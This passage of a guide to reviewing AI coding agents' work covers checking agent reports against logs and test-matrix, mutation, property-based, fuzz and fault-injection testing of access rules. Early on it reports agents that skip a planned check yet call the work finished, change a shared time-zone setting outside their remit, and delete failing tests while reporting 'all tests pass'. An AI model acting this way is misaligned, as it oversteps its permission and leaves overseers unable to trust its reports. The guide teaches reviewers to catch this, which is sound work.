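6. Compare the agent's report with its log, starting with claims that something is complete.

An invented review of the invoice page might produce this record:

| Commitment | Where the agent carried it out | Test or other evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for another company's invoice returns "not found" | The company comparison in `download_invoice` | Maria requests the garage's invoice and the handler refuses | Followed |
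| Only billing staff may download invoices | No role check anywhere | None, though the report claims the access rules are complete | Silent departure, so block the merge |
| The service records every download | In the document service instead of the handler, as the agent's report explains | One download creates one entry | Departure, acceptable if every download uses that service |
| The agent uses only the test database | Nowhere in the code | The database's connection log | Followed |
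| Error messages make sense to customers | The error page | Nobody has read them yet | Open until a person decides |

Sometimes an agent is right to depart from the plan. Suppose it discovers that invoices from before 2020 have no company number, so the planned comparison would lock customers out of their own records. If it stops, shows the evidence and proposes finding the company through the customer's subscription, the reviewer can approve the new approach, add a test in which Maria requests an old invoice that belongs to the garage, and save the amended plan. If the agent instead skips the comparison for old invoices and reports that the page is finished, every customer can read all the old invoices.

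Disclosing a departure from the plan does not make it acceptable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a sample audit of an agent that had to fix a date bug. The agent also tidied the file, changed a time-zone setting in the team's shared test system, and deleted two failing tests outside the area it was allowed to change. It reported the first two changes but said "all tests pass now" without mentioning the deleted tests. The tidying was easy to undo. The time-zone change still needed the team's agreement because it affected everyone, and omitting the deletions made the report misleading.

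Sun and colleagues' review tool for Codex checks whether a change to the planned approach needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval. For security-sensitive work, this can depend on what the change affects. If the agent moves a function to another file, it only needs to note this in the report. If it changes who can access something, weakens a check that refuses requests or removes a negative test, it should stop and ask whoever approved the rule.

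When reviewers find a departure from the plan that the agent did not report, they should also recheck any commitment they had accepted based on the agent's report. Reviewers also need a separate category for commitments they cannot assess, as Felder and colleagues had. For example, if nobody kept the database's connection log, the commitment to use only the test database stays unresolved, however many tests have passed.

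## What a test matrix covers and which failures it misses

The acceptance criteria for the document links describe a few situations, such as Omar trying to create a link as a guest. An agent can quickly add hundreds more by combining roles, actions and other conditions in a test matrix, and may then report that it has tested the feature exhaustively. A reviewer needs to know which factors and values the matrix includes, because the testing can be exhaustive only for those.

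### Factors, values and coverage

A factor is something the tester varies between tests, such as the user's role, and its values are the options to try. Each test uses one value of every factor. Six factors with four values each give 4,096 combinations, so testers often run only some of them. With t-way coverage, every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. For t = 2, at least one test has a guest downloading a file, at least one has a guest with an expired session, and at least one has a download with an expired session, but no test has to include all three conditions.

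A table of tests with this property is a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a factor. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, define it by what happens when someone picks any t columns: every possible combination of their values must appear in at least one row. For k factors with v values each, the basic quantities are:

```
all possible tests             v^k
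t-way combinations to cover    C(k, t) × v^t
fewest tests that could do it  v^t
```

If each of the k factors has v values, any t factors have v^t combinations of values. One test can include only one of those combinations, so the table needs at least v^t tests. But the same test also includes one combination for every other choice of t factors. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t of the k factors, so a short table can cover many combinations.

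*Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) gives an example with four factors: the payment service, web server, browser and database. Each has three options, so there are 81 possible tests and 54 pairs of options from different factors to cover. Each test covers six pairs, and ten tests are enough to cover them all, one more than the minimum of nine. But the ten tests may miss a failure that needs three or four particular options together.

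For the document links, an agent might propose this matrix:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | Administrator, employee, guest, link recipient |
| Relation to the document | Created it, has been given access, has neither |
| Action | View, download, read comments, create a link, turn off a link |
| Document state | Active link, expired link, link turned off, document deleted |
| Session state | Logged in, session expired, logged out |
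| Channel | Website, mobile app |

Multiplying the number of values for each factor gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 possible tests. The number of tests that t-way coverage requires is at least the product of the t largest of these numbers, which is 5 × 4 = 20 for pairs and 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 for triples.

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 181 | 20 |
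| Triples | 819 | 80 |
| Four factors | 2,050 | 240 |
| Five factors | 2,688 | 720 |
| All six factors | 1,440 | 1,440 |

A tool may not find the smallest possible set of tests. Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, built a program that searches for small covering arrays. For five factors with 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3 values, which is the list above without the channel, the smallest set it found that covers every triple had 83 tests.

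### What a smaller matrix can miss

Suppose a flaw in the finished feature lets a guest with an expired session download a document after someone has turned off its link. The failure occurs only when role, action, document state and session state each have one particular value. The other two factors don't affect it, so it appears in 3 × 2 = 6 of the 1,440 tests, or one in 240.

If the agent runs 80 tests and picks each one independently and uniformly at random, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is:

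```
(1 − 6/1,440)^80 = (239/240)^80 ≈ 0.72
```

The agent would need 718 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

Covering all triples helps only a little. In a suite of exactly 80 tests, each combination of role, action and document state would appear once, with only one of the three session states. The suite would therefore miss 160 of the 240 combinations of these four factors. Only four-way coverage, which takes at least 240 tests, guarantees that a test triggers a flaw like this.

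For this feature, the agent can probably run all 1,440 tests, since an automated check of one access decision usually takes a fraction of a second. Covering arrays are more useful when each test is slow or there are many factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a control panel with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. It takes 33 tests to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 for any four. The number of tests rises steeply with t, the number of factors in each combination, but only logarithmically with the total number of factors.

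Random tests can also achieve full coverage, but it takes many more of them. For ten factors with four values each, 151 well-chosen tests cover all the triples, while random selection needs more than 900. Sarkar and Colbourn explain that the first random tests cover about as many new combinations as carefully chosen ones, but later random tests mostly repeat combinations already covered.

### Why testers expect small combinations to be enough

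The case for smaller suites comes from studies of real software failures. Starting in 1999, researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reviewed failure reports and counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions.

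Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers recalls of devices such as insulin pumps and pacemakers from 1983 to 1997. The type of fault was identifiable in 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) examines 194 critical bugs in the Mozilla browser and 171 bugs in the Apache web server. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) adds 329 error reports from a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data.

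*Practical Combinatorial Testing* combines these results with two others, on network security products and on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

| Software | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
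| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in any of the six groups took more than six conditions to trigger, and in most groups three or fewer conditions were enough to trigger about 90% or more of the failures. NIST therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors when reliability matters a great deal. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

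The table's figures show how many conditions a test would have needed to trigger the failures studied, assuming the tester had listed the right factors and values beforehand. Except in the collision-avoidance software, where researchers had planted the faults, these were failures that people had already noticed and described. The figures are therefore not the percentage of bugs that a t-way suite will find.

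That assumption can be hard to meet. Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the browser reports appeared in only one report, so a tester would have had to think of each condition before anyone knew it mattered. Kuhn and Reilly also note that people may have found the easier bugs first. But some server reports listed every setting in use, including settings that may have been unrelated to the failure, so the counts for the server may be too high.

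Pairwise tests had mixed results when run on an experimental program that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. According to Kuhn and Reilly, tests of all single values and pairs of values found 88% of the bugs that affected whether the planner could produce a correct plan, but only half of the bugs in its interface to another component.

### Why access rules may need larger combinations

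Access rules usually join several conditions with "and", so the service refuses a request if any one condition fails. A test can therefore expose a missing check only if its request passes every other check, which makes missing checks harder to find with a small suite.

If the code for creating links never checks the user's relation to the document, a test can expose the flaw only by using a logged-in administrator or employee who neither created the document nor has access to it. Guests and link recipients may not create links, so they can't be used. The document must also still exist. A test with a logged-out user passes despite the missing check, because the service refuses the request on the grounds that the user isn't logged in.

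Only 12 of the 1,440 tests meet all these conditions. Covering every pair of values takes at least 20 tests. Twenty tests chosen at random would miss the flaw about 85% of the time, and 80 would miss it about 51% of the time. A pairwise suite would include a test that pairs "create a link" with "has neither", but that test might not also include a logged-in employee and an existing document.

The NIST percentages may be less reliable for authorisation, partly because authorisation rules can have more conditions than most decisions in code. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* suggests that failures involve few factors because most of those decisions are simple. Of 7,685 conditions in avionics software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. But the approved rule for creating a document link has five conditions. In the NIST data, network security products also had the lowest share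 of failures that needed only one condition.

Some security failures are simpler. The same guide reports that 93% of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities needed only one condition. A single malformed input may be enough for such an attack, while an attacker who exploits a missing ownership check sends an otherwise valid request.

A person who knows the rule can write the necessary test directly. For the invoice page, Maria requests the garage's invoice in a test where every condition is true except ownership. A reviewer can ask for one such test for each condition in the rule before considering whether the agent also needs 80 generated tests. If the agent generates a small suite, it should add these tests, because the suite may not include them.

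### Train programs where the tests found far fewer faults

Ahmed and colleagues tested how many faults combinatorial test suites would catch in 37 train-control programs developed by Bombardier Transportation in Sweden. The programs averaged ten inputs and 1,209 lines of code. The researchers created 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", reversing a signal, or swapping a timer that delays switching something on for one that delays switching it off. A suite caught a fault if the faulty version's output differed from the original's.

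| Coverage | Injected faults found, on average | Code branches exercised, on average | Number of tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 52% | 84% | 20 |
| Triples | 57% | 87% | 51 |
| Four factors | 60% | 88% | 106 |

The researchers had expected suites above pairwise coverage to catch more than 90% of the faults. The share caught ranged from none to all, depending on the program, and the differences between the three levels of coverage were not statistically significant. The company's engineers had written about 18 tests per program by hand. The researchers compared the number of tests but did not report how many injected faults the engineers' tests caught, so the study does not show whether experienced testers would have done better.

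These results seem to contradict the NIST figures because the two kinds of study measured different things. The NIST researchers mostly counted the conditions behind known failures, while Ahmed and colleagues ran tests with particular values. A fault that changes a limit from 5 to 6 needs only one condition to trigger it, but a test suite will miss it unless some test uses a value that one limit allows and the other doesn't.

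Injected faults may also differ from real ones. Bug databases contain only bugs that somebody noticed, and researchers can count a bug's conditions only if the report describes them. Researchers inject faults throughout a program, including in code that users rarely reach. Some injected faults can never affect the output, so no test could detect them. Ahmed and colleagues could not identify these harmless faults and counted them as missed, which lowered the scores by an unknown amount. They also cite evidence that tests which catch many injected faults tend to be good at catching real ones.

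But injection alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the faults in the collision-avoidance software were also injected, and 89% of them needed no more than four conditions. A more likely explanation is that the train programs run in a continuous loop and many contain timers or remember earlier inputs, so the result depends on when an input arrives as well as on its value. Kuhn and Reilly warned in 2002 that combinatorial testing would not be effective for most software that depends on the order of events.

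Access control can resemble either kind of software. A function that looks at a user and a document and returns "allow" or "refuse" has no timers or memory. But the whole document service has sessions that expire, links that people turn off and a cache of earlier decisions. A reviewer may therefore learn little about how the service behaves over time from good test results for the function.

### How a flaw can survive all 1,440 tests

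Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023) write in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that if every test in a t-way covering array passes, any remaining failure must involve more than t factors. The 1,440 tests cover every combination of the six factors, so if they all pass, any remaining flaw must depend on something outside the table, or the tests must have failed to reveal it.

A reviewer can first check whether the agent ran all 1,440 tests. Most systems have some impossible combinations, and Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) define an exhaustive suite as all the tests that satisfy the system's constraints. An agent might exclude the 120 tests in which a link recipient created the document, because only employees create documents. But if the bakery dismisses Maria and she keeps a link to a contract she wrote, she is a link recipient who created the document. The tests should also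 usually include combinations that the rules forbid. An agent might exclude guests creating links because the website shows guests no "Create link" button, but a guest can send the request without the button.

The most basic failures that a test matrix misses are those that depend on a factor nobody listed. Suppose the service sends files larger than 50 megabytes through a separate route that skips the access check. If every test uses a small file, all 1,440 tests pass, even though anyone who requests a large file gets it. Adding file size as a factor would expose the flaw, but only if someone knows that size matters. An agent that reads the code may find the separate route, so it should look for factors in the code as well as in the plan.

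A matrix can also include a factor but give it values that are too coarse. In this matrix, "has neither" groups the bakery's own employees who lack access with everyone at the garage. The tester might use a bakery employee each time and miss a bug where the code looks up the user's permissions in the bakery's records and lets the user in if it finds no record. The bakery employee has a "no access" record, so the service refuses. Someone from the garage has no record, so the service sends the document.

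Dates and amounts need particular care because programmers often make mistakes at their limits, for instance by writing "less than" where the rule needs "less than or equal to". *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of a system that ordinary employees may enter only between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays. It chooses eight times of day to test: the start and end of the day, plus each limit and the minutes just before and after it. A tester who represents "expired link" only by a link that expired last week would miss a fault that keeps links working until midnight on their last day.

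Earlier use of the service can also affect a test's result. Testers usually give each test a fresh database so that one test can't interfere with another. But this can hide the problem with the 24-hour cache in the agent's original plan, which appears only if somebody opened the link before it was turned off. To find it, a test must open the link, turn it off and open it again.

The test environment may hide other faults. The agent might test on one machine, while the company uses an outside network that stores copies of files, or several servers that take a few seconds to share changes. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors, including indirect ones in the surrounding system. They think combinatorial tests can still find such bugs if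 the indirect factors are present during testing. Dougherty and colleagues suggest covering each combination more than once when the same test can give different results from one run to the next.

Finally, the test oracle, which supplies the expected results, may be wrong. If the agent calculates those results from its original plan, which treated permission to view as permission to share, it will expect the service to let Omar share the bakery's car park agreement. In six of the 1,440 tests, a logged-in guest with access creates a link to an existing document. All six would pass because the code and the tests contain the same mistake.

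*Practical Combinatorial Testing* treats working out the correct results as the most glaring problem with large suites. The easiest solution is to check only whether the program crashes, but a service that sends a file to the wrong company usually doesn't crash. Testers can also put checks inside the code, or write a separate model of the rule to calculate the correct answer for each test. For the document links, the model could be a short program based on the rule that a person approved. The agent can write this program but should not derive it from the finished code, and someone should compare it with the rule line by line.

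A person could instead check a sample of the expected results by hand. Sorting the tests by expected result and reading the ones marked "allow", especially those for guests and link recipients, would work better than sampling at random. A random sample of 50 would include one of Omar's six tests only about 19% of the time. A mistaken "allow" is the dangerous kind of error here, and there should be far fewer "allow" tests than "refuse" tests.

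### A permission revoked as a download starts

The matrix covers guests with access and guests without it, but not a guest who loses access partway through a request.

Suppose Omar clicks "Download" for the car park agreement, and the service confirms that he has access. Ten milliseconds later, an administrator at the bakery removes his access. Ten milliseconds after that, the service opens the file and starts sending it to Omar, relying on its earlier check.

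All 1,440 tests can pass with this flaw in place. Each one sets up Omar's access, sends a request and compares the response with the expected result. The service correctly returns the file when Omar has access at the start and refuses when he doesn't.

The approved acceptance criteria don't settle the matter either, because they cover only the next request after a removal, and Omar's request had already arrived. The team therefore has to decide what should happen in each of these cases:

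| When the administrator removes Omar | Possible rule | Does the matrix test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the permission check | Refuse | Yes |
| After the check but before sending starts | Refuse | No |
| While the service is sending the file | Stop, or let this download finish | No |
| After the download has finished | Omar keeps his copy, but the service refuses his next request | Only as a new request without access |

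The third case is a business decision. Letting a small file finish may be harmless, but downloading a company's entire archive could take another hour. The service might have to recheck Omar's permission every few seconds and stop the download if he has lost access.

For the second case, the agent could add another check immediately before sending. That makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it, because the administrator could remove Omar just after the second check. It is more reliable to make the two operations take turns. When the service begins a download, it locks Omar's permission record, checks it, starts sending and then releases the lock. The administrator's change needs the same lock, so it waits. If the change gets the lock first, the download waits and then fails its check. Once the administrator's screen confirms the removal, no new download can start.

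A tester is unlikely to find the flaw by chance. If the gap lasts 20 milliseconds and the tester removes Omar's access at a random moment in the same minute, the chance of hitting the gap is one in 3,000. The tester needs a way to pause the service after the permission check, remove Omar's access and then let the service continue.

Testers can also build tables that cover different orders of events, which *Practical Combinatorial Testing* calls sequence-covering arrays. For any t events, every possible order appears in at least one test, though other events may come between them. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests can cover every order of any three. Omar's case needs only four tests to cover every order, because the service always checks permission, starts sending and finishes sending in that order, and the removal can come before, between or after those steps.

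This works only if the tester treats the permission check and the start of sending as separate events. If the table lists "download" as one event, the administrator can remove Omar only before or after it, and neither test exposes the flaw. An agent could then generate every order of the listed events and still miss the case where the administrator removes Omar between the check and the start of sending.

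Adding the timing of the removal to the original matrix as a factor with four values would raise the total to 5,760 tests, most of which would add little. A few separate timing tests for each action that reveals or changes something would usually be more useful.

### When a matrix is strong evidence

A matrix works best for code that makes one decision from a few known facts. Kuhn and colleagues described similar conditions in 2004, where the variables have few distinct values and the result does not depend on a complicated sequence of events. The function that decides whether someone may create a link could meet these conditions. If a person has approved the rule, the expected results come from that rule, and all 1,440 tests pass, the function is unlikely to handle those factors incorrectly. The team still has to confirm that every route into the service calls the function.

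A smaller covering array provides weaker evidence, but it can be sensible when tests are slow. It is good at finding unexpected interactions, such as a download that fails only in the mobile app with an expired link. For an access rule, it should supplement the tests that break one condition at a time.

When an agent calls its matrix exhaustive, a reviewer should ask:

- Where did the factors come from? The agent should have looked at both the approved rule and the conditions in the code.
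- What does each value stand for? For "has neither", the reviewer should ask whether the tests include someone from another company.
- Which combinations did the agent leave out, and what makes them impossible?
- Who or what decided the expected results, and did anyone check them against the approved rule?
- Which tests ran on the version that the team will merge, and did the agent skip any?
- Did the tests send real requests to the service, or only call one function?
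- Can permissions, links or sessions change during a test?

The reviewer can also ask the agent to replace the word "exhaustive" with an exact statement. For the document links, the agent might write: "All 1,440 combinations of the six listed factors passed on the version to be merged. The expected results came from the approved rule. Each test started with an empty cache, used a small file and kept permissions unchanged during the request." The reviewer can then see that large files, a filled cache and permissions revoked during a request still need testing.

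## How to test the tests and search beyond the matrix

Even a true report that every test in an agent's matrix passes means little if the tests would also pass on broken code. The quickest way to check is to break the code on purpose and rerun the tests.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing does this systematically. A tool puts one small fault into the code, such as "and" where the programmer wrote "or", and runs the tests. If they all pass, the reviewer has found a mistake that the tests don't detect. The mutation score is the share of faulty versions that make at least one test fail.

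*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a blunt version of this method. The benchmark asks agents to write tests for existing projects, then replaces the code under test with a version that does nothing. One task involved a function that processes email according to a user's rules in paperless-ngx, a program for organising documents. The broken version only returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test using messages that the program had already seen. Its assertions (the lines in a test that state what must be true) were that the function returned 0, that a counter of calls stayed at 0, and that two messages remained in the mailbox. All three are also true when the function does nothing. The reference solution used messages that the function had to mark, delete or move, so its assertions failed on the broken version.

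An access check can be broken in a similar way by admitting everyone or refusing everyone, and it takes different tests to catch each. The safer invoice handler refuses a request if the invoice doesn't exist or belongs to another company. Here is how three tests would respond to four faults in it:

| Fault in the handler | Maria requests the bakery's invoice | Maria requests the garage's invoice | Maria requests a number that doesn't exist |
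|---|---|---|---|
| Company comparison removed | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| "Is not equal to" changed to "equals" | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Check for a missing invoice removed | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Every request refused | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Together the three tests catch all four faults. Without the test for the garage's invoice, the suite would still score 75%, but the surviving fault would be the one that lets every customer read every invoice. A reviewer should therefore read the list of surviving faults as well as the score. Some of them will be harmless because they don't change what the program does.

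A single test can also score well without checking all the code it is meant to test. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) describes a test for a function with separate branches for upper-case and lower-case text. The test caught more than half of the injected faults but never checked the lower-case branch. Of the 37 faults, 35 were in the surrounding code, so the one that survived in the lower-case branch barely affected the score.

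### Why studies of agents' tests disagree

Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. This is a serious weakness for access rules, which exist to prevent unauthorized access. GPT-5.4 running in Codex performed best in the benchmark, writing acceptable tests for 44.4% of tasks.

Other studies are more favourable. Leith compared tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a real tool over several weeks with tests from Django and Pandas, two large, mainly human-written Python projects. For each test, Leith undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects, had three agents write new ones, and compared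 how many injected faults each suite caught.

Two other studies looked at how agents write tests but didn't measure how many faults the tests catch. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted weak assertions, such as checking only that a result exists, which almost any result would pass. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) counted how often changes to tests added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a login service.

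| Study | Measure | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leith | Tests that fail when the related code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% in Django, 95.4% in Pandas |
| Pasternak and colleagues | Injected faults caught by the whole suite | 72% to 82% | 62.5% for human-written suites |
| Goel and colleagues | Injected faults caught by tests the agent added | 68.1% | 77.1% for the benchmark's tests, 45.6% for existing tests in the same files |
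| Jhanglani and colleagues | Assertions classed as weak | 14.63% | 11.92% for people |
| Hora and Robbes | Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% for other commits |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure tests. A large suite can catch most small faults and still omit the one negative test that an expert would demand. *SWE Atlas* required an agent to detect the broken code and meet every mandatory item on an expert's list. Leith's main measure counts a test as effective if it fails when the change is undone. This is more lenient when the change introduced a completely new function, because undoing it leaves the test with nothing to call, so even a weak test fails. Leith also injected small faults into the changed lines and scored each test separately. Claude's tests caught 53.2% of these faults, compared with 48.0% for Django's and 45.0% for Pandas's.

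The figures on weak assertions are less reliable because Jhanglani and colleagues parsed the tests without running them. Their program did not recognise the plain `assert` statements common in one popular Python testing tool, and they concede that this undermines a direct comparison between agents and people. An exact assertion can also be useless, as with GPT-5.4's check that the result equals 0, which would count as strong because it names a specific value. Jhanglani and colleagues also found that agents tried more unusual inputs than people did. For example, 27.7% of agents' files tested zero, compared with 11.2% of people's.

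Results also depend on the project. In Pasternak and colleagues' study, every agent did better in Python than in C++, and the agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On the largest projects (5,000 to 10,000 lines), Codex's suites were about as good as the human-written ones. Many companies' systems are much larger. The human-written tests also differ in origin, since Django's go through a mature review process, while the 240 projects included many small ones.

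Newer models seem to write better tests. In Quay, another Python project that Leith examined, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. The commits that Hora and Robbes studied date from 2025, and Jhanglani and colleagues' data also comes from older agents, so both studies may understate what current agents can do.

Counting mocks does not show whether they were a bad choice. Leith describes a Django test that uses one to guard against a timing flaw, in which a file could change between the program's check that it exists and the moment the program opens it. The mock lets the test confirm that the program opens the file directly, without checking first. But an agent could also replace the document service's `can_view` function with a mock that always denies access, then check that the page does too. This would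 show that the page follows the result of `can_view`, but not that the real function would deny access to a dismissed employee.

Even capable agents sometimes write tests that treat buggy behaviour as correct. Pasternak and colleagues found flawed expected results in 11.1% of 675 Codex runs. In some of these, the agent had recognised that the code was wrong but still wrote the test to expect the faulty behaviour. Goel and colleagues found that agents usually wrote their tests after the fix, and few first showed a test failing on the old code. A reviewer can ask for that failing run as an easy check that the test detects the problem.

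These studies mostly cover ordinary software behaviour, so they don't establish how well agents test access rules. For a security-sensitive change, running mutation testing on the rule itself is more useful, with a separate faulty version for each condition removed, plus one that admits everyone and one that refuses everyone.

### Property-based testing

Mutation testing can show that the tests miss a fault in existing code, but it cannot add a check that nobody wrote. Other methods search for failures that are not in the list of tests. Property-based testing starts from a property (a statement that must hold for every valid input) and a generator that produces the inputs. A tool runs the program on many of these inputs, 100 by default in the Python library Hypothesis. When an input breaks the property, the tool tries to reduce it to the smallest input that still breaks it.

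*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list. One property is that the output must be in order. But a program that throws away half the numbers could pass that check, so a second property must require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

In the document service, the property for revocation is that no request begun after revocation returns the document. "After revocation" here means after the service has confirmed to the administrator that it removed the person's access, and before anyone grants it again. The inputs are sequences of actions:

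```python
@given(lists(sampled_from(["grant", "revoke", "view", "download"])))
def test_nothing_after_revocation(steps):
    service, omar, agreement = fresh_service()
    has_access = False
    for step in steps:
        if step == "grant":
            service.grant(omar, agreement)
            has_access = True
        elif step == "revoke":
            service.revoke(omar, agreement)
            has_access = False
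        else:
            reply = service.send(step, omar, agreement)
            if not has_access:
                assert agreement.text not in reply
```

The test keeps its own record of whether Omar should have access, so its expected results do not come from the service. A service that refuses everyone would pass, so the team needs a second property that requires the service to return the document while Omar has access.

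Suppose the service caches Omar's permission, as the agent's original plan did with link checks, and doesn't clear the cache when he loses access. The shortest sequence that reveals this is to grant access, open the document, revoke access and open it again. If each step is equally likely to be any of the four actions, and either viewing or downloading counts as opening, the chance that a random four-step sequence finds the flaw is:

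```
1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/64
```

A random sequence of ten steps has about a 31% chance of finding the flaw, because the four steps can occur with others between them. Running 100 such sequences would almost certainly find it. The team doesn't have to think of the cache beforehand, but it does have to include the right actions in the list. This test would miss a problem that appears only after the team restores a backup, because restoring a backup isn't in the list.

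A passing test shows only that the property held for the sequences the tool tried. The test also sends one request at a time, and its property covers only requests begun after revocation. To catch the flaw in which Omar loses access just as his download starts, the team needs a way to run the download and the removal at the same time, and another property requiring that no download start after the service has confirmed the removal.

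### Where the properties come from

An agent can derive the properties it tests from the requirements or from the code. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 25 applications that agents had built from written requirements. In one method, the agent wrote properties from the requirements before it read the code, while in the other it had only the code. Together the methods found 169 apparent bugs. Both methods found 70 of these, only the requirements-based method found 56, and only the code-based method found 43.

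The bugs found only by using the requirements were more often departures from how the product should behave. In a photo-sharing application, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. The test checked this after six different histories between two users. It failed only when the follower had asked to follow the account while it was private and the owner later made it public. In that case, the request stayed pending. The bugs found by reading only the code more often involved poor handling of malformed input, such as a shopping cart that crashed on an invalid quantity.

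A bug in a chat application shows why the approved rule should come first. The requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the code for showing the "remove" button did not. Both methods detected the contradiction, but the one based only on the code led to a proposal to change the server to match the button, which would have violated the requirements.

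The requirements-based method produced 566 tests, and the other method produced 1,384. The prompts also differed, so Shukla and colleagues do not credit the requirements alone for this efficiency. An AI reviewer judged the bugs in the 25 applications, and the researchers checked 25 of those bugs by hand. The method depends on detailed requirements, so it would help less when a team's plan omits the access rule.

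Agent-written property tests can find real bugs in established software too. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Forty-four duplicated existing reports, and maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136. But only nine of 30 failures the researchers sampled from the raw test results were real bugs. The others mostly took up investigators' time, so a team should ask the agent for a short reproduction of each failure and the sentence in the approved rule that it violates.

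### Fuzzing

Fuzzing needs less knowledge of what the program should do. It uses sample data and a harness, a small piece of code that passes data to the program. As *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) explains, a fuzzer feeds the program random or altered data and watches for abnormal behaviour. Modern fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the code. Tools called sanitizers detect memory errors that might not cause an immediate crash.

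Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026). Agents can now do much of the setup for fuzzing. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of agents that tested 20 C and C++ libraries without human help and found 102 bugs, 90 of which maintainers have acknowledged or fixed.

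An access flaw usually produces a normal-looking response, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes will miss it. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) suggests having agents write checks that expose such logic errors. In the document service, testers could put a different secret phrase in each company's test files and flag any response that shows a user another company's phrase without a valid permission. The fuzzer could then detect a leak that doesn't crash the program.

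Naziri and colleagues' comparison on two compilers suggests that fuzzing and property-based testing complement each other. Two specialised fuzzers found 23 and four crashes, and the agent's property tests found four. None of the crashes were the same. Most of the bugs the property tests found across all ten programs were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss.

The harness can also hide bugs. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) audited 586 harnesses in Google's service and found 53 quality problems. Repairing them exposed two library bugs, including one more than 25 years old in the encryption library OpenSSL. A long fuzzing run with no crashes is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked that the harness reaches the code that handles untrusted data.

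### Fault injection

Many failures happen when something a program depends on stops working properly. Fault injection starts with a system that normally works and a list of faults, such as a lost message, a slow reply or an unavailable database. The tester introduces one fault at a chosen point and checks whether the system still follows its rules. Injecting communication faults makes them repeatable, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

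To test revocation, a tester could let the service save the removal of Omar's access, then block the message that tells a second server to clear its stored permissions. If Omar's next request goes to that server, he may still get the document, even though the administrator's screen shows that he has no access. Another test could make the permission database unavailable and check that the service refuses access, as the approved rule requires. Both tests can check the same property as the sequence test.

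This shows how the system responds to the faults the team injected, but not whether the team chose the right faults or how the system would respond to two at once. Mutation testing also uses deliberate faults, but its purpose is to check whether the tests detect them, whereas the faults injected here are part of the conditions the finished system has to withstand.

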